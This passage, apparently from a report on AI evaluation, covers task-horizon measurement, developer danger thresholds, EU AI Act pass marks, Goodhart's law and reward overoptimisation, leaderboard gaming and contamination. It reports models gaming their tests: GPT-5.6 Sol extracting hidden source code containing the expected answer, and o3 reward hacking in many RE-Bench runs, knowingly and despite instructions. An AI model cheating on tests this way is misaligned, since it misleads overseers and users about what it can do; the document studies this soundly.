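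The other difficulty is that the horizon depends on the choice of tasks. In a note on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter for visual computer use than for software tasks, and that Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about two minutes. A ten-hour horizon on software tasks therefore supports claims only about software and similar tasks.

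Naam makes this objection using companies' own data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He argues that the length of task AI can complete with 80% success in OpenAI's real research work grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than projections from METR's chart imply. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), agents succeeded without help on an estimated 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks in October, up from 23% in March, and on 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. The success rate also depended on the kind of work. It was 79% for monitoring training runs and 25% for writing code for running models.

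These figures are good evidence that METR's horizons overstate what agents can do unaided in ordinary research. They are weaker evidence about the pace of improvement, because researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. The rates for longer tasks also at least roughly doubled in seven months, so OpenAI's data do not show that progress has stalled.

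METR has since changed its tests, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) presents its latest results. METR added much longer tasks and others that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relies on a report in MIT Technology Review. For example, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the resulting evaluations useful. The pass mark for such tasks is an expert's opinion, so the earlier questions about which people to ask, and how many, apply here too.

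### When a model cheats

An evaluator must also decide which runs count as successes. In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run with the same kind of harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. The result depended almost entirely on how METR treated such runs:

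| Cheating runs count as | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Missing data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR considers none of these figures a robust measurement.

Each rule depends on an assumption about what Sol would have done without cheating. Counting the runs as failures, METR's usual practice, assumes that Sol couldn't have solved those tasks honestly, though it may have cheated only because that was quicker. Counting them as successes credits Sol with abilities it never showed. Leaving them out left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model, so that option isn't neutral either.

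Counting cheating attempts as failures is right for someone who wants to hand over work, because a program that copies the expected answer is no use to a customer. But someone worried about danger needs to know what the model could do if it tried, and 11.3 hours may be too low for that purpose. METR based its conclusion that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

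### Danger thresholds

The hospital can estimate how often a wrong dose harms someone. Nobody has a comparable figure for AI-assisted attacks on power grids, so developers set *danger thresholds* based on what a model can do and tie safeguards to them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches a High level until the company has sufficiently reduced the risks. A model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development.

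In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model reaches the Critical level for cybersecurity if it can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, written after a 2025 revision, calls the High level vague and the Critical level extremely high. It also raises the concern that a model must automate attacks to reach High, since AI could greatly help human hackers well before that.

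Test scores do not translate directly into these levels. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reports that OpenAI's models rose from 27% to 76% on a hacking exercise between August and November 2025. OpenAI did not name a score that counts as High, but said it would plan as though each new model could reach that level.

Showing that a model has crossed a threshold is very different from being unable to rule it out. One verified break-in proves that a model can break in. If a model fails in all 40 attempts, its success rate could still be as high as 7% at 95% confidence, and an attacker may be able to try hundreds of times. A poor harness may also have caused the failures. A developer that acts only on proof will therefore tend to act late, while one that acts whenever it cannot rule out danger will impose some unnecessary safeguards. The second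 policy makes sense if a missed danger is much worse than an unnecessary delay.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical capability in its model Astra. After more tests, it announced in *Path to Astra* on 1 September that it now believed Astra met the threshold.

A score can also fall in the danger range and still be judged inconclusive. Anthropic tested how well a version of Claude Mythos 5.1 trained to help with any request could run influence campaigns. Its score fell in the range associated with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic classed the result as inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and the targets were simulated people. These objections are fair, but they would have applied equally to a reassuring score. A developer should therefore decide in advance whether such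 a test can count as evidence.

### Anthropic's threshold for faster research

Anthropic's threshold for AI research shows how much can depend on the wording. The company's earlier policy set it at a model that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher or dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. A separate weapons threshold covered models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

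Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in February 2026 and clarified the definition of the research threshold in April, after readers found it unclear. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists further updates to the research threshold and to the one for novel biological and chemical weapons.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a model meets the current research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, which is a much higher bar than replacing one entry-level researcher. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects capabilities improving twice as fast as they would have without AI's help. In that case, AI must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to bring even greater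 acceleration if it continues.

Because the threshold depends on what caused the acceleration, a chart of progress alone cannot show whether a model has crossed it. In *Overview*, hugobowne summarises Anthropic's assessment of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview. Progress on a general capability index had sped up by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3, depending on where the analysts placed the break in the trend. Anthropic still judged that the model had not crossed the threshold, because it attributed the acceleration to human research.

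By August, the public risk report put the acceleration at "less than a factor of 2". METR had access to the unredacted version and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. As Zinner reports, METR thought the public text understated the acceleration. METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking it had not. Both statements are literally compatible with 1.97, but no measure of AI progress is precise enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter.

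METR then investigated further, and its central estimate was that capabilities in October were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times, according to thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. That interval is too wide to establish a doubling or rule one out, though Ajeya Cotra of METR read the findings as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR thought that AI probably caused most of the acceleration. Outsiders can check little of this because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

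On 10 November, Anthropic declared in a filing for investors that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, Anthropic had said in its report on Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The statements are consistent because one concerns a single model and the other concerns the company's direction. It is also reasonable to act on a forecast, because benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But a forecast is harder for outsiders to test than a score, and Anthropic did not say in the filing which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected.

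Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has since raised its safety and security standards for training its next generation of models and delayed the start of that training by at least six weeks.

OpenAI's thresholds are changing too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. In late November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed that all leading developers share thresholds based on *perplexity*, together with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text:

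perplexity = e^(average log loss per token)

A model that gives each correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, and better models have lower perplexity. Developers can measure perplexity easily and precisely, and it keeps improving after ordinary benchmarks saturate. But it depends on the text and on how a model splits words into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. More importantly, there is no known way to calculate the amount of harm from a model's perplexity. OpenAI calls perplexity the closest approximation to a model's IQ, so it could trigger closer examination, but it is a poor measure of danger by itself. OpenAI's proposed criteria for passing the first threshold are based on how well people can monitor the model.

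### Pass marks in European law

Developers write and revise these frameworks themselves. The European Union's AI Act instead legally requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as those used in hiring, to test them against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's intended purpose (Article 9(8), European Commission's *Article 9* page).

"Prior defined" guards against choosing the pass mark after seeing the results. Suppose an unsafe system has a 5% chance of passing each of five independent tests. A provider that runs all five and reports only the best has a 23% chance of presenting the system as safe. "Probabilistic" is there because no test can prove perfection. The hospital's limit would have the required form if the provider wrote it down beforehand as, for example, a failure rate below 1%, with 95% confidence, on patients like those the hospital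 treats.

Article 9(8) gives no numbers, so the provider has to justify the ones it chooses. Teichmann's *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* examines how the Act relies on precaution and proportionality to decide which risks are acceptable. Those principles can rule out an absurd pass mark, but two careful providers could still choose different pass marks for the same use.

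The duty does not apply yet, because the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the obligations for high-risk systems. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the new dates are 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists directly, including hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety law.

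## Why does optimising for a metric make it less informative?

Once a contract or a product launch depends on a pass mark, developers have a reason to target the score itself. In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..." (quoted in *Embedded Agency*, 2019). For example, a central bank might notice that one measure of the money supply rises before prices do, and start to restrain it. If banks then move their lending into forms that the measure leaves out, the measure stops predicting prices. Donald Campbell, one of the two psychologists behind convergent and discriminant validity, wrote, arguably before Goodhart, that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it. The familiar wording, "When a measure becomes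 a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern in 1997, though *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) credits Keith Hoskin with the reformulation that she made popular.

### Four mechanisms

These sayings describe an outcome but don't explain it. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms that can produce it, often together.

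*Regressional* Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a developer trains 50 versions of a model and releases the one with the highest benchmark score. That version is probably good, but it probably also got lucky with the benchmark's items, so its score overstates its quality.

*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system into a range where the metric no longer tracks the goal as it did before. Developers often train chatbots with a *reward model*, a model that predicts which of two answers people will prefer. If longer answers were better in the reward model's training data, it may also give high scores to very long answers, even when the extra words no longer help.

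*Causal* Goodhart occurs when someone changes the metric without changing what made it informative. Suppose long answers are better only because a model that knows more has more to say. Training a model to write at length then makes its answers longer without increasing what it knows. In the extremal case, a developer can benefit from training for longer answers by stopping before they get too long, but here even a small push towards length doesn't help.

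*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to collect the payment. A company that tunes a model to a leaderboard is acting like the breeders. The model can also be the other party, as when GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the expected answer from hidden source code in METR's tests.

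### A high score is partly luck

Noise alone has a predictable effect. Suppose a system's score is its true quality plus independent noise, and both follow normal distributions centred on zero. The expected quality of a system with score m is

E[quality | score = m] = m × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

If quality and noise have equal variance, a system that scores three units above average should be only 1.5 units above average in quality. Very good systems are rare, so a score that high more often comes from a fairly good system with some luck. If the noise has three times the variance of quality, the expected quality drops to 0.75 units above average, and at nine times it drops to 0.3.

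Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact metric can avoid this effect, but *Embedded Agency* suggests that it is the easiest variant to correct for, because an evaluator who knows how noisy the test is can discount the score. The discount can change which system ranks first. Suppose quality has a variance of 1, system A scores 3 on the test above, and system B scores 2 on a longer test whose noise has a variance of 0.2. A's expected quality is 1.5 and B's is 2/1.2 ≈ 1.67, so B is the better choice.

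Selection also makes the score less informative about the systems that remain. When quality and noise have equal variances, score and quality correlate at 0.71 across all systems, but at only 0.38 among the top 10% by score and 0.30 among the top 1%. The correlation drops because the top systems have similar scores but still differ a good deal in quality. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that with normal noise this correlation falls very slowly towards zero as selection gets stricter. Majka and El-Mhamdi call a case like this "benign", because expected quality keeps rising anyway. It still makes sense to pick the system with the highest score, but the order of the top systems is weak evidence of which is best.

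### When stricter selection does harm

Huge errors almost never occur with normal noise, but they are more common when the error is *heavy-tailed*, and this can remove the whole benefit of selection. Suppose a developer generates 100,000 candidate systems whose quality is normally distributed with a variance of 1. Each system's score equals its quality, except that a bug in the scorer adds 20 units to the scores of 10 systems of ordinary quality.

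| Systems kept, by score | Average true quality |
|---|---|
| All 100,000 | 0 |
| Top 1,000 | 2.64 |
| Top 100 | 3.06 |
| Top 10 | 0 |

Stricter selection helps until it leaves only the systems with the bug, and then the developer might as well have chosen at random.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang found the same pattern with a smoother error. They gave quality a limited range and let the error follow a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are fairly common. As selection became stricter, expected quality first rose, then fell sharply and ended where it would have been with no selection. They suggest that when score and goal correlate at 0.9, selecting more strictly than the top 49% can be counterproductive. This is too pessimistic as a general rule, because in their own analysis the harm starts much later if quality also has a heavy tail, and does not occur if quality has the heavier tail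 of the two.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a recommendation system shows how a large error can arise without a bug. The designers know what a user likes but underestimate how far past recommendations will shift the user's stated preferences. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the designers' measure and the user's true satisfaction correlated at 0.8. The version with the highest measured score, 61,099, had a true score of 986, while the best version had a true score of 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang describe the model as very simplified and don't treat it as compelling evidence about real systems, but it shows that a correlation of 0.8 is not enough to make a metric safe to maximise.

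Developers usually try to limit such harm by penalising a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. They measure the distance by *KL divergence*, which compares the probabilities that the original and trained models give to the same outputs. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) show in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward's error is heavy-tailed, a model can earn an arbitrarily high reward under such a penalty while being no more useful than the original. If the error is light-tailed, relaxing the penalty lets the best model become arbitrarily useful. The error in the reward models they measured appeared light-tailed, but they warn that this may not hold for future sources of reward.

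### Measuring overoptimisation

To see how far training can go before a real reward model fails, researchers need to know the true reward, and human ratings are expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the human judges with a model:

1. They took a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the "gold" standard and had it label 100,000 pairs of answers.
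2. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels.
3. They optimised a GPT-3 language model against a proxy, either by *best-of-n* (writing n answers and keeping the one the proxy scores highest) or by *reinforcement learning* (repeatedly adjusting the model so that high-reward answers become more likely).
4. They scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

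The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, these curves fitted the gold score well:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

α reflects how much true reward the first steps bring, and β reflects how quickly further steps stop helping. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, choosing the best of 10 answers gives a true gain of 0.83 and the best of 150 gives 1.00, but the best of 60,000 gives only 0.66. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β) = 2.

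Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000. They then tested it up to 60,000, so they were checking a prediction rather than only describing results they already had. They also noted that simple, normally distributed noise can't explain the fall in true reward, which would keep rising under such noise. They attributed most of the fall to extremal Goodhart, as the language model's answers become less and less like those the proxy learned from.

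Larger proxies and more labels reduced the problem. A larger language model gained less from optimisation, but its true reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Penalising KL divergence had about the same effect as stopping training earlier. The experiment's main limitation is that the gold model was itself a reward model, so the results could show how far a proxy departs from its labels, but not how well those labels reflect what people want.

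Later work has mostly confirmed the rise and fall. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports similar patterns across newer training methods and model sizes. It also reports that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows overoptimisation, but by less with each round.

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

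best achievable gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

When a developer trains a proxy on M comparisons and allows a KL divergence of K, the data can't support further gains once K exceeds roughly log M. Optimising beyond that point risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Adding data raises the best achievable gain slowly. Going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M but raises that gain by only about 41%.

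Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons. It fitted far better than growth in proportion to M or √M. But for their smallest proxy, it was statistically indistinguishable from growth in proportion to log M. The square root is therefore less certain than the broader conclusion that extra data brings diminishing returns. They selected or reweighted answers from a fixed model instead of training a new one, and used no human ratings.

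### Can anyone locate the breaking point in advance?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can know beforehand when optimisation will start to do harm. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Training never produces a system that fully meets its objective, because models, data and computing power are limited.
2. The objective only approximates what developers want, because nobody can write human preferences down as a formula.
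3. Whether further optimisation helps or harms depends on the tail of the resulting error compared with the tail of true quality.
4. Nobody can know these tails, because nobody can express true quality mathematically.
5. A general-purpose system can go wrong in so many ways that its error is unlikely to have the thinner tail.

They conclude that continued optimisation plausibly leads to harm by default and could end in people losing control of AI systems, and that developers therefore need a principled limit on it.

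The first two premises are hard to dispute. The third relies on proofs about a few families of distributions, as Maier and colleagues acknowledge. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that factors other than the tails also matter. In one of their examples, large errors tend to go with low quality, and a somewhat lighter (but still heavy) tail makes quality fall faster as the score rises. An evaluator who knew only how thick the tails were could therefore misjudge the risk of quality falling.

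The fourth premise is weaker. A teacher who can't define a good essay can still mark one, and people can rate samples of a model's answers at several stages of training. Gao and colleagues forecast the true reward well beyond the range of their first data, although they had a gold model to measure that reward. Rating samples works when quality declines gradually, but a random sample can easily miss a rare, large error, such as the bug that helped only 10 systems in 100,000.

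A developer can also calculate a safe stopping point from a weaker assumption. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the proxy and the true reward as directions in space and derives when to stop if the angle between them is below a known limit. Somebody still has to justify that limit, and stopping at the safe point may miss out on true reward that further training would have added.

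The fifth premise is mostly a judgement. Kwa and colleagues measured light tails in present reward models, which is evidence against the premise for those models, but not for every future one. If the tails are unknowable, that is also a poor reason to assume the harmful case by default.

A further difficulty with the conclusion is that nobody can show that a proposed limit lies below the breaking point without knowing where that point is. Maier and colleagues suggest stopping early to leave a safety margin, or restricting a model's capacity. Their argument gives a good reason for such caution where a failure would be irreversible, but it can't establish how much margin is enough.

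### Why public test sets lasted longer than expected

Benchmarks offer evidence against the most pessimistic reading of Goodhart's law. Researchers used the same public test sets for years and used the results to design their next models. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) warns that a test set is no longer a true test once model builders have information from it, and calls the resulting error *adaptive overfitting*.

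In theory the error can be large. If somebody fixes k models before seeing any results on a test of N items, then with 95% confidence every measured accuracy is within

√(ln(2k/0.05) / (2N))

of the true one. This grows very slowly with k. But if the designer of each model can see all earlier scores, the error can grow in proportion to √(k/N), as *The Benchmark Lottery* (2021) explains.

The larger error comes from an attack that Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described in 2015. In a simple version, somebody submits random answers to a yes/no test many times. Whenever a set of answers scores below 50%, they reverse it. For each item, they then submit the answer that most of the sets give. Each set is right only slightly more than half the time, but the majority does much better. For a test of 10,000 items, the two situations compare like this:

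| Models tested | Fixed in advance: largest error at 95% confidence | Random-answer attack: expected error |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0 points | 3.2 points |
| 1,000 | 2.3 points | 10 points |
| 10,000 | 2.5 points | 29 points |

After 1,000 submissions, the attacker would score about 60% without knowing anything about the subject, and would still score 50% on new items.

Ordinary researchers have overfitted far less than this. In 2019 Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred competitions on Kaggle, a website where teams compete to build predictive models. They compared results on the test data that teams had repeatedly scored against with results on fresh data from the same source. According to *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021), they found little evidence of substantial overfitting. Results on the rebuilt ImageNet test and on a new test set for CIFAR-10, another image benchmark,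 had suggested the same. Models lost accuracy on the new CIFAR-10 test set, but *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) attributes most of that loss to differences in the new data.

Researchers have proposed several explanations for why practice beat the worst case:

- People try to build better models, not to extract the answer key. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) notes that better guarantees are possible if they check only whether a model beats the previous best and ignore the others.
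- Competing models make many of the same mistakes, so testing 100 of them gives far fewer than 100 independent chances to be lucky.
- Many benchmarks have more than two possible answers. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) finds that this makes overfitting harder, and ImageNet has 1,000 classes.

These explanations are compatible, and the competition results don't show how much each contributes. The evidence also doesn't mean that reuse is harmless. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined searches for the best *hyperparameters*, settings such as how fast a model learns. About 40% of the searches showed some sign of picking a worse setting by following the validation score too closely.

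### Does this carry over to today's models?

The reassuring studies mostly concern models that learned from a separate training set, so their developers could learn about the test only through scores. On a test of 10,000 yes/no items, one score carries at most about 13 bits of information, while the answer key contains up to 10,000. When a language model is trained on web pages, its training data may include the answer key itself. Roelofs and colleagues looked for overfitting that builds up gradually through repeated scoring, so low overfitting on Kaggle is no evidence that a public benchmark is free of contamination.

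In reinforcement learning, a training run can use its scorer far more often than a research team checks a leaderboard, and it reinforces answers that score well, whether or not they are good. This makes it more like the random-answer attack than ordinary research. Gao and colleagues found clear overoptimisation, whereas the Kaggle study found little overfitting.

Developers can reduce the risk by training on tasks outside the benchmark, which leaves the test items unused. But if the training tasks and the benchmark share a kind of scorer, such as a reward model that favours long answers or program tests that check too little, the model may still learn to exploit it. The model would then gain the same unearned points on fresh items scored the same way, so the comparison that reassured researchers about Kaggle could not detect the problem.

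## How have developers and models gamed AI benchmarks?

A score can be wrong because a developer gamed the test, because the model did, or because the test's makers made an honest mistake. Gaming only raises scores, while mistakes can raise or lower them. Some of SWE-bench's faulty tests rejected correct programs, and others accepted incomplete ones. Intent is often hard to establish, because a developer whose web data happens to contain a benchmark's answers gets the same unearned points as one who put them there on purpose.

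### Private tests at Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena began at the University of California, Berkeley. Visitors type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. By April 2025, according to Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, people were using its scores to judge billions of dollars of investment. The Arena calculates them with the Bradley–Terry model, in which

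P(i beats j) = πᵢ / (πᵢ + πⱼ)

Here πᵢ is the strength of model i. The published scores show strength on a logarithmic scale, where a model with a 100-point lead over another wins about 64% of the votes between the two, excluding ties.

This calculation assumes that each model's votes are an unbiased sample. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that private testing broke this assumption. They analysed about 2 million votes on 243 models and found that some developers could test several unreleased variants and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 variants in March 2025, just before it released its Llama 4 models. Google tested 10 between January and March, and academic laboratories tested none.

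Publishing the best of several scores helps even if every variant is the same. Suppose a developer enters N copies of one model, and each copy's score is the true score plus normally distributed noise with a standard error of σ. On average, the best score exceeds the true one by

c(N) × σ

where c(N) is 0.56 for two copies, 1.54 for 10 and 2.00 for 27. With a standard error of 11 points, the developer gains about 6, 17 or 22 points without improving anything.

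Real variants also differ in quality. If their true scores have a standard deviation of 15 points and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 11, the measured scores have a standard deviation of √(15² + 11²) ≈ 18.6 points. The highest-scoring of 27 variants should then score about 37 points above the average variant. About 24 of those points reflect a real advantage with Arena voters, and the other 13 are luck.

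Singh and colleagues tried this on the Arena. They entered two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the two confidence intervals overlap. They do overlap, and a 17-point gap is unremarkable for two copies with a standard error of 11. But a developer who could hide the lower score would still have moved past those four models by luck.

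The size of the advantage is less certain. The paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from 10 variants, and elsewhere about 50 points from 20 variants. By the formula above, the first figure implies that the scores have a standard deviation of 65 points, and the second implies 27. LMArena said the researchers had chosen the spread arbitrarily. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said the effect shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

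New votes remove the luck, but only after the launch, when a high ranking is probably worth most, and they don't remove the advantage of having chosen a better variant. LMArena considers that advantage a good thing, because it thinks a benchmark should help developers find their best model. It also says any developer may enter as many variants as its capacity allows, under a policy public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues believe only some developers knew this. Several of them work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its own product, so neither side is neutral. LMArena did promise that if a developer had tested more than 10 variants at once, it would mark the model's score as provisional until the model had 2,000 fresh votes.

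Singh and colleagues could not calculate how much Meta gained by choosing among its 27 variants because they had no access to the variants' scores. Still, choosing the best score undermines the theory behind the Arena's formula. They also cite a report by The Verge that the version of Llama 4 Maverick Meta entered was an experimental one tuned for conversation, not the one it released. A score earned this way is of no use to buyers, because they cannot get the model that earned it.

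### Training on the Arena's prompts

Developers also receive many of the prompts that visitors send to their models. Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of the Arena's data and Google 19.2%. To see what such data are worth, they trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on different mixtures and compared them with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from the Arena:

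| Share of Arena data in training | Wins on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

LMArena replied that the result is not evidence about human votes, because ArenaHard is a fixed test judged by a language model. Singh and colleagues chose ArenaHard because its rankings correlate at 98.6% with the Arena's, but that correlation may not hold for models trained on Arena prompts. The flat MMLU scores are also weak evidence that the gain is only overfitting, because training on chat prompts should not be expected to teach a model more facts. The experiment still shows that training on Arena data can greatly raise a model's score on Arena-like prompts without a broader improvement. If developers use the data this way, the Arena's ranking becomes less useful to anyone whose questions differ from those of Arena visitors.

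### Measuring contamination with fresh items

Developers can search their training data for test items, but *BAITBENCH* (2026) points out that exact matching misses paraphrases and data derived from a benchmark. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) describes a more thorough search, which compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items for shared passages, near-copies and similar meaning. Even this search cannot show whether the model had already seen test items in earlier training.

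Outsiders can rarely search a model's training data, but they can write new items of the same kind and see whether the score drops. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this for GSM8K in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, using a new set of problems called GSM1k that matched its style and complexity. Some models' accuracy fell by up to 8%, and several model families did worse on the new problems at almost every size.

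Models that were more likely to generate GSM8K's own text tended to lose more accuracy on GSM1k, with a rank correlation of about 0.6. This correlation supports partial memorisation, though it leaves most of the variation between models unexplained. The new problems might have been harder, which is how Recht and colleagues explained the drop on the rebuilt ImageNet test, but harder problems alone would not obviously produce the correlation.

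A later study, *Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), changed the numbers in GSM8K problems and counted errors of logic. Gemma 2 2B did 6 points worse on the mildly altered problems than on the originals, and Mistral 7B did 4 points worse. GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 7B did about 1 point worse, while two other models did 2 points better. Having seen the originals should not make a model do better on the altered versions than on the originals, so gaps of a point or two may be noise.

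Other methods give very different answers. *DCR* (2025) estimates contamination without fresh items and lowers Qwen2.5-7B's score on GSM8K from 59.5% to 38.0%. The adjustment multiplies the score by one minus the estimated contamination:

59.5% × (1 − 0.361) = 38.0%

This is right only if contamination accounts for 36.1% of the model's correct answers. If it did, changing the numbers in the questions should have lowered the score by far more than the one point the other study found for Qwen 2.5 7B. The studies may have used different versions or settings, but the DCR adjustment assumes a loss that a fresh-item test measures directly. A clear drop on equivalent items is a failure of consistency, because two tests of the same thing give different results.

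### Training on the task without the test items

A model can gain points without having seen any test item if its developer trains it on the same kind of task. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, do not consider this cheating, but they show that it distorts comparisons. They tested 56 *base models*, which have had general training but no separate tuning for conversation, and fitted this formula to the scores:

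A = α · max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

A is accuracy, C is the computing power used in training, c is the point where scores begin to rise, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones. θ is therefore the advantage of newer models over older ones trained with the same computing power. It was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

The researchers then gave every model the same practice before testing it, using about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. The newer models' advantage fell to half a point on each test and was no longer statistically significant. Models trained with more computing power still scored higher afterwards, so the practice had not removed all differences between models.

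The researchers also created the advantage themselves by taking older models and training one copy of each on the practice material. The trained copies led the untrained ones by 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and the lead disappeared once all the copies had been trained on that material.

Two further benchmarks, ARC Challenge (school science questions, unrelated to ARC-AGI) and HellaSwag, help to distinguish practice from contamination. In their usual form, a model's answer is the option to which it assigns the highest probability as a continuation of the question, and newer models did no better than older ones. When the researchers listed the same answers as multiple-choice options, newer models did better. Memorised answers should have helped in both forms, so familiarity with multiple-choice questions is the better explanation.

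The raw scores seemed to support the claim that newer models learned more from the same amount of computing, but the practice experiment removes most of that support. The scores can still be useful to someone who just wants word problems solved.

### How often do models cheat?

In reward hacking, the model does the gaming. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports how often this happened with an early version of o3, an OpenAI model, on two sets of tasks:

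| Tasks | Runs with reward hacking | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 39 of 128 | 30% |
| HCAST (mostly software) | 8 of 1,087 | 0.7% |

o3 cheated in all 21 runs of one RE-Bench task, which make up more than half of the 39 cheating runs. Without that task, the RE-Bench rate would be 17%. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on RE-Bench because it could see the whole scoring function, though those tasks may also have been harder. Readers therefore can't learn much about a model from an average cheating rate unless they know which tasks it includes.

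Misunderstanding does not explain all of these runs. After o3 had produced one plan to cheat, METR asked it ten times whether the plan followed the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks, it consistently claimed that its actions did follow the user's intention. On the task where METR tried telling o3 not to cheat, it cheated in 80% of runs both with and without the instruction, although METR ran each version only 20 times.

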